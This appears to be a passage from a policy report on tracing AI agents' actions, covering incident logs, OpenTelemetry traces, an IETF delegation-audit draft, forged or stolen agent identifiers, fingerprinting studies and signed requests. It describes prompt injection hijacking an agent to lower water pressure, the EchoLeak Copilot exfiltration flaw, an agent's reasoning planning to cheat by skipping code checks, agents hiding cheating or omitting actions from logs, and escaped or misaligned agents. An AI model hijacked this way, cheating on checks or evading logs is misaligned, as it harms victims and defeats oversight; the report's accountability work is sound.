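Chan and colleagues describe logs that range from a summary of an agent's behaviour, or a sample of its actions, to a record of everything it does. A deployer could also log only actions above a certain level of significance. More detailed logs are more useful to an investigator, but they cost more, take more expertise to analyse and reveal more about users. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that a regulator might require full logs where an agent works in a high-risk setting.

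A significance threshold can exclude the most important event. If the maintenance company logged only actions that change something, it would record the command to pump 7 but not the visit to the supplier's page, even though a prompt injection would start with that visit.

How much detail a log needs also depends on what the investigator wants to find out. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) covers logs from tests of agents, which can range from a few model calls to thousands of steps. An investigator who wants to know what an agent can do may need only the steps it took, but one who suspects it of cheating also needs its full instructions to tell which steps broke the rules.

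### What investigators need

Ezell and colleagues borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators look for a chain of causes. They divide the causes of an agent incident into three groups. System factors come from how the developer trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from its task, its tools and the information it finds. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting, and the term doesn't imply that the agent has a human-like mind. After the pressure drop at the utility, investigators might want to test one possible cause from each group.

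| Possible cause | Group | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The company's software failed to filter out the planted instruction | System | The filter's own log, and a list of recent changes to it |
| An engineer had given the agent too much access | Contextual | The agent's permissions at the time |
| The model took the planted instruction for part of its task | Cognitive | The model's full input, reasoning and output |

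The surrounding software decides what reaches the model, so the model's log isn't enough. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent fails to fix a bug because it doesn't receive all the error messages. Someone who read only the agent's answers might conclude that the model had ignored the messages.

Many models also produce a reasoning trace, text in which they work through a problem before acting. The trace can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning contained a plan to cheat by skipping some checks on its code. But the text doesn't always reflect how a model reached its decision, and penalising a model for writing about cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. If the maintenance agent's reasoning mentions the planted instruction, that is good evidence that the instruction mattered, though it may have mattered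 even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

Without these records, investigators have trouble explaining an incident. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the public advisories that Copilot's defences had failed to catch the email, but not whether the model had misidentified the attacker's instructions as the user's or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Outsiders also couldn't judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

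Some important facts never pass through the agent. Ezell and colleagues want deployers to record the state of a tool before, during and after the agent uses it, such as the contents of a shopping basket. For the utility, this would include pump 7's earlier setting, because without it a reader can't tell whether lowering the setting to 2 bar was a drastic cut or a small one. They also want deployers to record how the agent gained access to the tool, for example through the user's password, the developer's password or an account the agent created.

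Investigators who want to rerun an incident need the complete input, the exact model version and settings such as the random seed, a number that fixes the chance element in the model's answers. They may also need access to the model and to the company's own software. A developer is unlikely to hand over either, so Ezell and colleagues propose secure access programmes for serious cases.

### Traces that agent software already produces

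Programmers already log much of what their agents do because they need to find faults. Many use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that gives programs a common format for recording their work. The format divides a job, called a trace, into single operations, called spans. Each span contains the trace's ID, its own ID and the ID of its parent, the operation that started it. The maintenance agent's trace might look like this:

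```
trace 71c
  span 1  invoke_agent   pump-helper
    span 2  chat           (the model decides to read the page)
    span 3  execute_tool   read_web_page
    span 4  chat           (the model decides to lower the pressure)
    span 5  execute_tool   set_pressure
```

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define fields for the agent's ID and version, the conversation, the model requested and the model that produced the response. Claude Code can fill in several of these fields, according to documentation from Honeycomb, which sells tools for analysing such data. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that OpenTelemetry moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and that the repository had no official release as of 21 August.

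These traces are a good start, but their default settings suit programmers better than investigators. They leave out message text by default, so the maintenance agent's trace would show that it read a page and then changed the pressure, but probably not the planted instruction. Operators can also save money by keeping only a sample of traces, which is enough for measuring speed but may discard a trace that an investigator needs. The software can only infer the model's provider, so that field can be wrong if the request goes through a relay.

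Programs also label their spans inconsistently. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, a proposal for the widely used website-building system Drupal, reports that Drupal's AI tools mark related calls with undocumented prefixes. Every program that displays a trace has to decode these prefixes itself, and a recent change introduced one that no existing program could read.

### The IETF auditing architecture

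A trace of this kind shows which operation started which, but not what the user wanted or who had permitted it. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose adding both, in a form that works across companies. Under their September draft, the user, the agent and the service each write records of their own part. There are four kinds:

- interaction records, for prompts, replies, approvals and refusals;
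- action records, for what an agent did, written at the point where the action took effect;
- delegation records, for a grant of authority from a person or agent to another agent, including its limits;
- authorisation transition records, for any change in permissions, such as an approval, a withdrawal or an expiry.

All the records from one job share a trace identifier, and each also includes the ID of the event that led to it. The agent sends these identifiers with its requests, either in a header or inside its access token. An auditor can therefore collect the records later and put them in order, and no central system has to monitor the agents as they work.

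The draft offers two optional safeguards against forged or altered records. Attestation can show what software produced a record. A transparency log is a list whose operator can add entries but not remove them. The log issues a receipt for each record, after which the record's author can't deny having made it or change it undetected. To keep a conversation private, the author can register only its hash. Neither safeguard makes a record accurate, since an agent can still register a false statement.

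### Finding the agent that booked the wrong flight

In one of the draft's examples, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without linked records, the user can't tell which agent to blame. The draft's sample records describe a calendar entry, but the same fields would work for the flight booking.

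Suppose Priya asks for an economy ticket to Berlin that she can cancel, for at most €200. The airline charges the agency €840 for a business-class ticket, and the agency bills Priya. The records, which all carry the trace identifier "trace-berlin", might contain the following:

| Record | Parent | Written by | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| int-1 | None | Priya's app | Priya asks for a cancellable economy ticket, up to €200 |
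| auth-1 | int-1 | Priya's app | Her agent's permission changes from "search" to "search and book", within those limits |
| del-1 | auth-1 | Priya's agent | The agency's agent may book a cancellable economy ticket, up to €200 |
| del-2 | del-1 | Agency's agent | The airline's agent may book any ticket, up to €900 |
| act-1 | del-2 | Airline's booking system | The airline's agent books a non-cancellable business-class ticket for €840 |

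In full, the agency's delegation record might look like this, where "max_eur" is again a made-up field:

```
{
  "event_id": "del-2",
  "trace_id": "trace-berlin",
  "parent_id": "del-1",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-01T10:02:00Z",
  "type": "delegation",
  "delegator": { "type": "agent", "id": "agency-agent" },
  "delegatee": { "type": "agent", "id": "airline-agent" },
  "scope": ["flight.book"],
  "constraints": { "max_eur": 900 }
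}
```

An auditor would begin with the ticket and follow the parent IDs back to Priya:

1. The airline's agent booked a ticket for €840. It had permission to book any ticket up to €900, so it stayed within its limits.
2. The agency's agent gave that permission, although its own covered only a cancellable economy ticket up to €200. This is the error.
3. Priya's agent passed on exactly the limits she had set.

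Priya should therefore ask the agency for her money back. The airline's agent would have been at fault if del-2 had contained her limits, and her own agent would have been at fault if del-1 had left them out.

The time of an approval can also matter. Suppose Priya had approved any ticket up to €900. An authorisation record from 10:01 would show that the agency's agent was not at fault, because she had widened the permission before the agent passed it on. An approval at 10:10 would not clear the agent, because the purchase had already been made. Kühlewind and Birkholz want auditors to be able to work out which permissions were in force at any moment, since permissions can change several times during a long job.

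The agency's agent might also have lied by writing Priya's limits into its record while asking the airline for any ticket up to €900. The airline's record of the request would contradict the agent's, and if the agent had signed the request, the airline could prove what it had received. Being able to compare records in this way is the main advantage of having each party write its own. The comparison fails if the airline refuses to record the request or conspires with the agency, and Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design solves neither problem.

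The records also don't show why the agency's agent dropped the limits. To learn whether it misread them, ran into a software fault or was following instructions to sell expensive tickets, an investigator would need the agency's activity log and the agent's standing instructions.

### Progress toward a standard

The draft is still an individual proposal, and its field names are placeholders. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF in May for a session to form a working group. The request lists OAuth, Web Bot Auth and several other IETF efforts that overlap with the proposal. Most of the plan would extend or combine existing standards, and only the common record format would be entirely new. The IETF declined the request on 6 July 2026 and published no reason with the decision.

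The IETF held a session in San Francisco in November. The agenda set aside 90 minutes, including half an hour for open discussion of the group's scope and charter and ten minutes for closing questions. It ruled out presentations of particular solutions. Flanagan wrote about the meeting on 1 December but reported no decision on a working group, so it remains unclear whether the IETF will take up the work.

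### How logs fail

A log that an agent writes itself is unreliable. If planted instructions can make the agent lower a city's water pressure, they may also be able to make it omit that action from the log. The company can reduce this risk by having separate software record everything that passes between the model and its tools, where the model can't edit it. But the company still controls that software, so Kühlewind and Birkholz want someone independent to run the auditing service. They also allow each agent to run its own store of records and exchange copies with the agents it deals with. This is simpler, but it requires more trust in each agent's operator.

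Links to sub-agents are easy to lose. If the agency's agent doesn't pass on the trace identifier, the airline's records will still exist, but nothing in them will point to Priya. The same can happen when one step uses an older kind of login, such as a cookie or an API key. Sweeney, an engineer who commented on the proposal in May, asked how a chain of delegation would stay intact in that case. Many steps will use these logins, since agents often run on shared keys. Logs can also end when a user starts a new agent with an old agent's memory, and Chan and colleagues suggest that investigators may have to combine the two agents' logs.

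In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings, which help to show where links are most likely to break. An organisation that governs all the agents involved can make them all pass on the identifier. Organisations that share a platform can agree to pass it on, though each has to rely on the others. No central authority can require this on the open internet, where agents that attack strangers operate.

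In mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both offered approved customers "zero data retention", under which they didn't normally store inputs or outputs. Businesses have good reasons to want this, such as protecting trade secrets, and a model company can still scan for abuse in real time. But after an incident, it would have little to give investigators. Ezell and colleagues suggest strict rules on who qualifies. Customers can also keep their own logs, so the maintenance company could protect its secrets from the model company and still have a record of the planted instruction.

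Ordinary logs may not last long enough either. Ezell and colleagues report that, in mid-2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. An agent that quietly weakened a pump's settings might not cause a failure until the sixth week, after the default period had ended. Chan and colleagues point out that some harms appear only after an agent has stopped running, so its logs may have to be kept long afterwards. Ezell and colleagues propose that deployers keep logs for longer when an agent can spend money, handles dangerous information or does other risky work, even if nobody has reported a problem. This is a sensible compromise, but it works only if the deployer recognises the risk in advance.

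Keeping logs longer costs more, but how much more depends heavily on how the deployer stores them. Many agents send their whole history back to the model at each step. If an agent takes 1,000 steps and each adds 2 kilobytes of text, storing the full input every time would take about 1 gigabyte, while storing only the new text would take 2 megabytes. An investigator could still rebuild each input if the log also recorded when the software had shortened or edited the history. Screenshots from agents that use a browser take up far more space than text.

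Personal data is a harder problem than storage. An agent with access to someone's files may copy medical letters or other people's messages into its log. Chan and colleagues note that data protection law may restrict what a deployer can do with such data. They also warn that if agents take over enough of a person's activities, the agents' logs will form a record of that person's life, which a government or a deployer could abuse.

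Like any identifier that several companies share, a trace identifier also creates a tracking risk. Even without Priya's name, it can reveal how large a job is, which agents took part and how they divided the work. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest giving each service a different identifier where possible, or encrypting the identifier so that only an auditor can read it. A company could also replace the list of earlier agents with a meaningless code before a request leaves its network, and keep the record of what the code stands for. An investigator would then depend on that company's records, as with role keys.

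### Limits on who can read the logs

Deployers can keep detailed logs without letting everyone read them in full. Chan and colleagues propose limiting how many records each party can see and in how much detail. A regulator that wanted to know how often agents change settings at water utilities could receive statistics. A researcher studying prompt injection could receive individual logs without users' names. Someone investigating the pressure drop might need the names, but only for a few records.

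Access could cover all records, only the results of an approved search, or only particular records that an investigator has shown a compelling reason to see. Chan and colleagues suggest that an independent third party approve requests that identify users. They also mention data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide who can use the data. Routine access to names can sometimes be justified, and they give the example of a US financial regulator that collects the identities of traders above a certain size so that it can combine their activity across several brokers.

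Ezell and colleagues propose a similar division for incident reports. The report would contain either a redacted log or only the parts that reveal nothing about the user, such as some tool replies. The deployer would keep the full log in case investigators asked for it.

Narrow requests work well when investigators know which records they need. After the pressure drop, they could ask the maintenance company for one instance's log from a single morning. The night-time attacker sent no instance or trace identifier, so investigators would have to ask each model company to search all its customers' sessions for the utility's address. That search would expose many innocent users and would miss an attacker who ran a private model.

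## Forged, stolen and missing identifiers

The night-time attacker sent no identifiers. It could instead have copied a trusted crawler's name, signed its requests with a key stolen from the maintenance company, or planted instructions that made the company's own agent attack the pumps. Each method would mislead investigators at a different point in the trace.

| What happened | What the utility's log shows | Which link breaks |
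|---|---|---|
| An attacker copies a well-known bot's User-Agent string | The bot's name | From the request to the product and its deployer |
| A thief signs with the company's key | A valid signature from pumpcare.example | From the signature to the deployer |
| A thief uses Priya's access token | A valid grant from Priya | From the grant to the user |
| Planted instructions redirect the company's agent | A genuine signature and a genuine token | From the act to the person who directed it |
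| An agent declares nothing | An IP address and perhaps a browser's name | From the request to anyone except the cloud company or internet provider |

### Copied names

Attackers copy the names of AI bots because many websites let those bots in. Estimates of how often they do it vary widely.

The most independent figures come from *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), which examined 3.9 million page requests to one institution's 36 websites over 40 days. Most well-known bots connect almost entirely from one network. Microsoft's network, for instance, supplied 99.76% of requests in the name of GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler. Where one network supplied over 90% of a bot's traffic, the researchers treated requests from other networks as possible fakes. They found relatively few, spread across 18 bots, including GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Of 9,103 requests in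 Googlebot's name, 33 looked fake (about 0.4%), as did 381 of 15,132 (2.5%) in the name of Baiduspider, a Chinese search engine's crawler.

These are probably undercounts, because the institution was already filtering out suspected fakes. The method also misses impostors on the same network as the real bot, and ClaudeBot's usual network belongs to Amazon, which rents servers to anyone. But some of the suspicious requests may have been genuine, since a company can use more than one network.

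Companies that sell bot protection report higher rates, but they have an interest in doing so, and their figures differ. In 2025, HUMAN Security found that 5.7% of traffic bearing an AI crawler's name was fake. It put the rate at about 16.7% for ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question. However, the description of HUMAN Security's chart gives a very similar number, 16.41%, as ChatGPT-User's share of all fake traffic, which is a different measure. DataDome's *AI traffic report* for February 2026 gives PerplexityBot the highest rate of any bot, at nearly 2.4%, so ChatGPT-User's rate must have been less than about a seventh of HUMAN Security's figure. The two companies may have different customers or different tests for a fake.

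Even a low rate of forgery can mean many forged requests. DataDome counted 16.4 million requests that falsely claimed to come from Meta's crawler and 7.9 million that falsely claimed to come from ChatGPT-User. By comparison, DataDome's *Businesses struggle to identify AI agent traffic* reports 7.9 billion AI agent requests across its network in January and February.

Search Engine Journal found impostor crawlers even in the logs of a new site with almost no visitors. They impersonated the most trusted crawler most often, and some used Googlebot strings for products that Google had retired years earlier.

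In August 2026, GreyNoise's *Threat actors posing as AI crawlers* described scanners that used the names of 13 AI crawlers from eight companies while searching for passwords, private keys and cloud access keys. Requests under six of the names came from the same 824 IP addresses in almost equal numbers, which suggests one operator was behind all six. According to PPC Land's *Scanners posing as ClaudeBot hunt credential files from 824 addresses*, the fake ClaudeBot string matched the real one exactly. However, the scanners using those six names never requested robots.txt, while Anthropic's real crawler made 12% of its requests to that file and never requested a credential file.

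Copied names are the easiest of these problems to fix. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are posing as AI crawlers to hunt for exposed credentials*, AI companies publish the addresses their crawlers use, so a site can check whether a request came from one of those addresses. Signed requests would also expose an impostor who had copied the name but didn't have the signing key.

### Stolen keys and tokens

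A thief with a real credential passes those signature checks. Cloudflare's *2026 threat report* (2026) describes criminals who use malware to collect live session tokens, which websites issue to people who have logged in. Anyone who holds a token can act as the person it was issued to, without needing a password or a phone code.

Agents give thieves more credentials to look for. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors internet attacks, recorded scanners searching for files where AI coding assistants keep their settings and credentials. The scanners also looked for unprotected MCP servers, which connect agents to tools and data such as a company's files and databases. The fake crawlers that GreyNoise found were also looking for credentials, so attackers can copy a crawler's name as a first step towards stealing them.

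If a thief used the maintenance company's signing key to change a pump's pressure, the utility would trace the request to the company instead of the thief. The company could help by searching its activity logs for the request. If none of its agents had sent it, theft would be a likely explanation. If the thief had used Priya's token instead, the trace would lead to her. She could say she never asked for the change, and the company could check whether her agent had been running at the time.

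But a guilty company could also delete the entry from its log and claim that someone had stolen its key. If someone else may have had the key, the signature can't prove who used it. The company could make its denial more credible by registering each log entry with a transparency log when it creates the entry. It then couldn't remove an entry unnoticed, though it might still have left some out from the start.

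Deleting the stolen key from the company's directory doesn't help investigators decide who sent the requests that have already arrived.

### Genuine agents with planted instructions

When planted instructions hijack the maintenance company's agent, the utility can still correctly identify the instance, the company, Priya and perhaps the model. But investigators would be wrong to assume from this that Priya or the company wanted the pressure to fall.

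To avoid this mistake, investigators have to find the text that caused the action, which may be in the company's log, and then find out who wrote it. The supplier may have written the instructions, or an intruder may have changed the page, so they would also need records from the supplier and its hosting company.

They also can't rely on visiting the page themselves. The supplier may have changed it since, and some websites show different pages to different visitors. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) tested this from a campus network by requesting 19,678 pages under various names. Between 3.2% and 4.6% of sites altered the page for visitors using the names of AI bots. Most of these sites did the same for an unknown bot, and the difference specific to AI names was at most 1.7 percentage points. The study counted all kinds of alterations, so it doesn't show how common planted instructions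 are. Because the page can vary, the company should keep the text its agent received and not just the page's address.

Better authentication doesn't prevent hijacking, and could make the results worse if the utility gave signed agents more freedom. Narrow permissions would help more. If Priya's token had only allowed reading pressures, an agent following the planted instructions could not have used it to change them.

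### Agents that declare nothing

If an agent gives no identifier, the utility has only an IP address and any traces the agent's software leaves. Attackers have an obvious reason to withhold identifiers, but operators of harmless agents may have reasons too.

*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* found that between 17.7% and 27.8% of sites refused visitors that declared themselves to be AI bots, depending on the name they gave. Crawlers that collect training data were refused most often. Fewer of the less popular sites, ranked from 10,000th to one millionth, refused bots that fetch pages for users (7.8% to 10.9%).

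These figures may overstate how much access an agent loses by identifying itself. The requests came from a campus rather than the AI companies' own networks, so some sites may have refused them because the declared name didn't match the network address. Sites also refused other well-known automated programs about as often, which suggests that most sites weren't singling out AI. Still, an operator who expects a fifth of websites to turn away a declared agent has a good reason not to declare it.

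### Misaligned and escaped agents

A misaligned agent pursues a goal that its developer, deployer and user didn't intend. An escaped agent runs outside the environment its deployer put it in. Both are hard to trace because the person who would normally explain the agent's actions may not know about them.

Suppose a company in the rival state runs a software-testing agent that starts probing the water utility, though no one told it to. What investigators see depends on the identity the agent uses.

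- **The deployer's own identity.** The signature leads quickly to the company, which can stop the agent. But the request looks the same as one the company ordered. Investigators who search the log for planted instructions won't find any, and the company then has to persuade them that none of its staff gave the order.
- **Borrowed credentials.** The trace leads to a third party that had nothing to do with the agent. Investigators will probably suspect a human thief and look for someone with a motive.
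- **No identity.** The agent looks like the night-time attacker. The best lead is the machine it runs on, as long as the company renting that machine kept records.

ID schemes and activity logs mostly rely on agents acting through the deployer's software, which attaches the ID and writes the log. If an agent acts some other way, the deployer may have no record of what it did. The company in the rival state could search its logs, find nothing and honestly deny involvement, even though the agent was its own. The utility's government might later discover the connection and conclude that the company lied.

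Investigators therefore need records that neither the agent nor its deployer controls, such as those kept by the model company and the cloud company. A deployer can also help by reporting a missing or misbehaving agent before a victim complains. Such a report might have shortened the search for the owner of the agent that broke into Hugging Face.

### How a forged ID could frame someone

A third party might want the utility's government to blame the rival state. It could leave an identifier that points to a company in that state and count on ministers having to decide before anyone can check it.

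The fake ClaudeBot requests show how this might look on a small scale. A website owner who read only the names in the log would have concluded that Anthropic was searching for passwords. GreyNoise could clear Anthropic because it had records of the real crawler's behaviour and could see that requests using several companies' names came from the same addresses. The water utility has only its own log, which covers one attack.

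A signature is harder to forge than a name, so people will rightly give it more weight, but this also makes a stolen key more useful for framing someone. If a government treated a valid signature as proof of who had attacked it, anyone who stole a key from a company in a rival country could provoke a dispute between the two countries. Hijacking the company's agent might frame the company even more convincingly, because the request really would come from its agent, with a genuine signature, and the company's own log would record that the agent had sent it.

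An innocent company may find it hard to defend itself. It would have to show its logs to a foreign government during a crisis, and its own government might forbid this. The foreign government could take the refusal as a sign of guilt, or suspect the company of editing any logs it did hand over. A guilty company could claim that someone had framed it.

To guard against forged or stolen identifiers, investigators can ask how hard each piece of evidence would be to fake, and whether a single break-in could have produced all of it. For example, if a company kept its keys and tokens on one server, someone who took over that server could have produced a matching signature, token and IP address, so the three shouldn't be counted as independent evidence. Payment records from a bank and call records from a model company are more independent, because the intruder couldn't alter them from that server.

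### Recognising agents by their fingerprints

Fingerprinting can help when an agent gives no identifier or a false one. It relies on incidental traits of the agent's software, such as how it opens an encrypted connection or moves a mouse pointer. Three studies from 2026 tested it on agents that use web browsers.

In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) built ten versions of a test website, one unprotected and nine with different defences against bots. They visited the sites themselves and sent twelve tools, including six AI agents, to do the same. After discarding failed visits, they analysed 1,383. They trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, on different kinds of evidence.

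| Evidence | Visits classified correctly |
|---|---|
| How the tool opens an encrypted connection | 45.4% |
| IP address and network | 59.6% |
| Both of the above | 80.6% |
| Browser details, such as screen size and number of processor cores | 93.1% |
| All of the above | 99.3% |

The classifier could tell all six agents from people and from each other, but defences such as CAPTCHAs and Cloudflare's free bot protection didn't stop them all. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, an Anthropic agent that works inside the user's browser, passed every defence when they ran on the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Modes meant to make some agents harder to detect often made them easier to detect, because they gave the browser an unusual combination of traits.

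The test included only 40 human visits, all from two of the researchers' Linux machines, so each run of the classifier was tested on about eight human visits. A real website would receive visits from people on thousands of different devices.

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) collected more human data for *FP-Agent*, from 56 students who used their own computers. They also ran each of seven agents 1,000 times. The agents and students booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a test site, where a script recorded 418 browser features and 50 features of the visitor's behaviour.

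Behaviour was a better way to tell the agents from people. The agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, while people's pointers moved continuously. The agents also typed faster and more evenly than people. ChatGPT Agent pasted text with the Windows shortcut Ctrl+V even when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V.

Wang and colleagues measured their classifier's success with the F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false alarms and is 1 when there are none. The classifier scored 0.82 using browser features alone, because several agents running on the same computer looked identical. It scored 0.999 using behaviour alone and 1 using both. On a task that wasn't in the training data, it scored between 0.63 and 0.80 using behaviour alone and at least 0.93 using both. Cloudflare's free controls fully blocked only one of the seven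 agents, Manus, probably because it identifies itself.

The third study, *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), ran six agents 30 times each and compared them with 30 people and three ordinary crawlers. On one of the test site's deliberately awkward pages, a button appeared only when the pointer passed over a panel, and just two of the agents clicked it. Using both behaviour and network traits, the study's classifier identified all the agents and people correctly. Network traits alone worked poorly for Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, whose connections looked almost the same. The classifier also needed more than a few requests to be accurate, and its F1 score was only a little above 0.6 after the first three.

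A classifier that scores almost perfectly in a laboratory can still make many mistakes on a real site. Suppose one visit in a thousand comes from an agent and the classifier mistakes 0.7% of people for agents. In a thousand visits, it would flag the one agent and about seven people.

The best evidence, typing and mouse movement, also depends on the visitor using a browser. The water utility's attacker guesses passwords and may contact the server directly, leaving neither to record. The utility could still examine how the attacker opened its connections, but that was among the weaker kinds of evidence in these studies.

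### Following text into a chatbot

*Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works only when a chatbot repeats text that a bot collected. The researchers set up 20 websites about invented people and companies, and each site gave different facts to different visitors. One crawler might read that Alice lived in New York, while another read that she lived in Los Angeles. If a chatbot later said that Alice lived in Los Angeles, its information probably came from the second crawler.

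Each site contained ten of these facts, known as canary tokens. After two months, Seiden and colleagues asked 22 chatbots about the sites and accepted a match only if a chatbot repeated at least two tokens given to the same crawler. Each token had at least a thousand possible values, so the odds of two matching by chance were about one in a million.

Researchers matched 18 of 22 chatbots to at least one crawler. Six of these chatbots had text from visitors that identified themselves as ordinary browsers such as Chrome. Ten had text collected by a search engine's crawler, and in several cases the search engine belonged to a company other than the chatbot's. A website owner could therefore block every crawler that a chatbot company admits to using and still find the site's text in the chatbot's answers.

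An investigator can use this to connect an anonymous visit to the chatbot that used the text. But where a search engine was involved, the visitor was the search engine's crawler, not the chatbot company's. The text can also be old. Twelve of the chatbots kept repeating facts from the sites after the researchers had taken some of the sites offline and told bots to stay away from the rest.

### What these methods identify

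None of the four studies identified the user behind an agent or a chatbot.

| Study | What it identifies | What could make it unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Fayolle and colleagues | The agent product | New versions, and computers or browsers unlike those in the test |
| Wang and colleagues | The agent product | Unfamiliar tasks, and agents that behave more like people |
| Kang and colleagues | The agent product | New versions, and possibly a different model inside the same agent |
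| Seiden and colleagues | The crawler whose text reached a chatbot | A chatbot company that changes its source of web pages |

Identifying the product sometimes also identifies the operator. Only OpenAI runs ChatGPT Agent, so investigators with a good match know which company to ask for records. Anyone can run OpenClaw, which is free software, so a match with it leaves a very large number of possible operators. When an agent runs on the user's own computer, much of its browser fingerprint comes from that computer. The fingerprint might therefore help show that two visits came from the same machine, but the studies didn't test this.

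The fingerprints will probably need frequent updates. Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools change during their four months of work, and Wang and colleagues saw ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint change during theirs. Kang and colleagues expect their classifier's accuracy to fall as agents develop, but didn't test it on later versions. Wang and colleagues' classifier can't identify an agent that wasn't in its training data.

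Some traits may last longer than others. Fayolle's and Wang's teams both found that ChatGPT Agent reported a 1280 by 960 pixel screen and 13 processor cores, so those details weren't specific to one experiment. But a developer could change either in a single update. New versions should affect the canary tokens less, because the tokens don't depend on how the software works. Seiden and colleagues warn, however, that a company could try to detect them.

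An investigator using a fingerprint months after an attack should therefore compare it with fingerprints of software versions from the time of the attack. This is possible only if someone has already collected them.

### What a missing signature tells an investigator

Fingerprinting might show that the utility's visitor was an AI agent. Its lack of a signature would then be more suspicious if most harmless agents signed their requests.

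A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a clue, such as a missing signature, by comparing how often it appears under one explanation with how often it appears under another. Suppose hostile agents never sign. If 5% of harmless agents sign, the other 95% lack a signature too, so the ratio is 1/0.95, or about 1.05, and a missing signature is almost no evidence that an agent is hostile. If 95% of harmless agents sign, only 5% lack a signature, and the ratio rises to 1/0.05, or 20.

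The table applies this to a utility where one agent in a hundred is hostile. All the figures in this calculation are illustrative.

| Harmless agents that sign | Likelihood ratio for a missing signature | Chance that an unsigned agent is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2 | 2.0% |
| 95% | 20 | 16.8% |

Even in the last row, about five out of six unsigned agents are harmless. A missing signature would justify a closer look or a limit on requests, but not an accusation.

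The calculation changes if the utility can't tell agents from people, because people's browsers don't sign requests. Suppose 90% of harmless visitors are people and 10% are agents, and 95% of those agents sign. Then 90.5% of harmless visitors send unsigned requests, and the ratio falls from 20 to about 1.1. So even if nearly every honest agent signed its requests, the utility would still need fingerprinting or some other way to tell agents from people.

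Some hostile agents will also sign, using stolen keys or newly registered domains. If one in ten does so and 95% of harmless agents sign, hostile agents are 18 times as likely as harmless ones to lack a signature, down from 20 times if no hostile agents sign. If only 5% of harmless agents sign, a signature is evidence that an agent is hostile, because hostile agents are twice as likely as harmless ones to have one. So while few harmless agents sign, a site shouldn't assume that an unfamiliar signed agent is safe.

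The utility could require every contractor's agent to sign requests to the pages that control its pumps, and make people log in to those pages separately. An unsigned request there would be a strong warning, even if signatures were still rare elsewhere. The utility could refuse the request at once, but it would still have to find out who sent it.

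## Who signs, who checks and why many do not

No one seems to have published the share of AI agents' web requests that are signed. Several large companies sign at least some of their agents' requests, but researchers who surveyed thirty leading agents at the end of 2025 found only one that did. Many operators have good commercial reasons to make their agents look like ordinary browsers instead.

### The first signers

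In 2024, websites recognised AI bots mainly by their names and network addresses. Cloudflare kept a list of "verified bots" whose operators were open about who they were and what their bots did. Lee writes in *The age of agents* that Cloudflare added three categories to the list that year, after OpenAI announced three bots with different purposes.

Cloudflare began accepting signatures for this list on 1 July 2025, and on 28 August it added a separate category for "signed agents". A signed agent works for whoever is using it, for example to book a flight, whereas a verified bot, such as OpenAI's training crawler, works for its operator. The first signed agents were ChatGPT agent, Goose (an open-source agent from Block) and the browsers that Browserbase and Anchor Browser rent out for agents to control.

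A signed agent's signature often identifies the company that supplies the browser rather than the agent's operator. If an agent in a rented browser attacked the water utility, the signature would lead investigators to the browser company, which would then have to look up its customer. An operator can avoid this by adding its own signature. For example, Cloudflare's URL Scanner runs on the company's rented browser, Browser Rendering, but has a separate signature.

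OpenAI adopted signatures for Operator, which let ChatGPT take actions on websites. Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* explains the benefit to websites, which could check a published key instead of maintaining a list of addresses. Amazon and Google later adopted signatures too. Rijo gives the following status for the main signers, excluding browser companies, as of September 2026.

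| Signer | What it signs | Where the signature leads |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent's requests | OpenAI |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which companies run agents | Its customers' browser traffic | Amazon, which plans separate keys for its customers |
| Google | Some of its agents' requests, as an experiment | agent.bot.goog, a Google address |

Proxies do most of the checking. Cloudflare checks signatures across its network, and the web host Vercel supports them too. Fingerprint's *Web Bot Auth* also lists Amazon's cloud business and Akamai, another large content delivery network, though Fingerprint sells bot detection and has an interest in the protocol's success. Nati Elimelech's *web-bot-auth*, a personal blog post, reports that Amazon's web firewall has let verified agents through by default since November 2025, at least in some set-ups.

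Cloudflare counts an operator's traffic as verified only after the operator has registered its key directory, so the maintenance company could sign every request correctly and still be unverified. Google advises websites to keep checking addresses and to treat signatures as a supplement. A site that required signatures today would turn away some of Google's genuine agents.

### Thirty agents and one signature

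*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the best survey of what agents declare. It covers 30 widely used, general-purpose agents as of 31 December 2025.

- For 21 of the agents, they found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI.
- Seven published stable User-Agent strings and address ranges, so a site could check them.
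- Six used User-Agent strings like Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses, much as a person would.
- One, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests.

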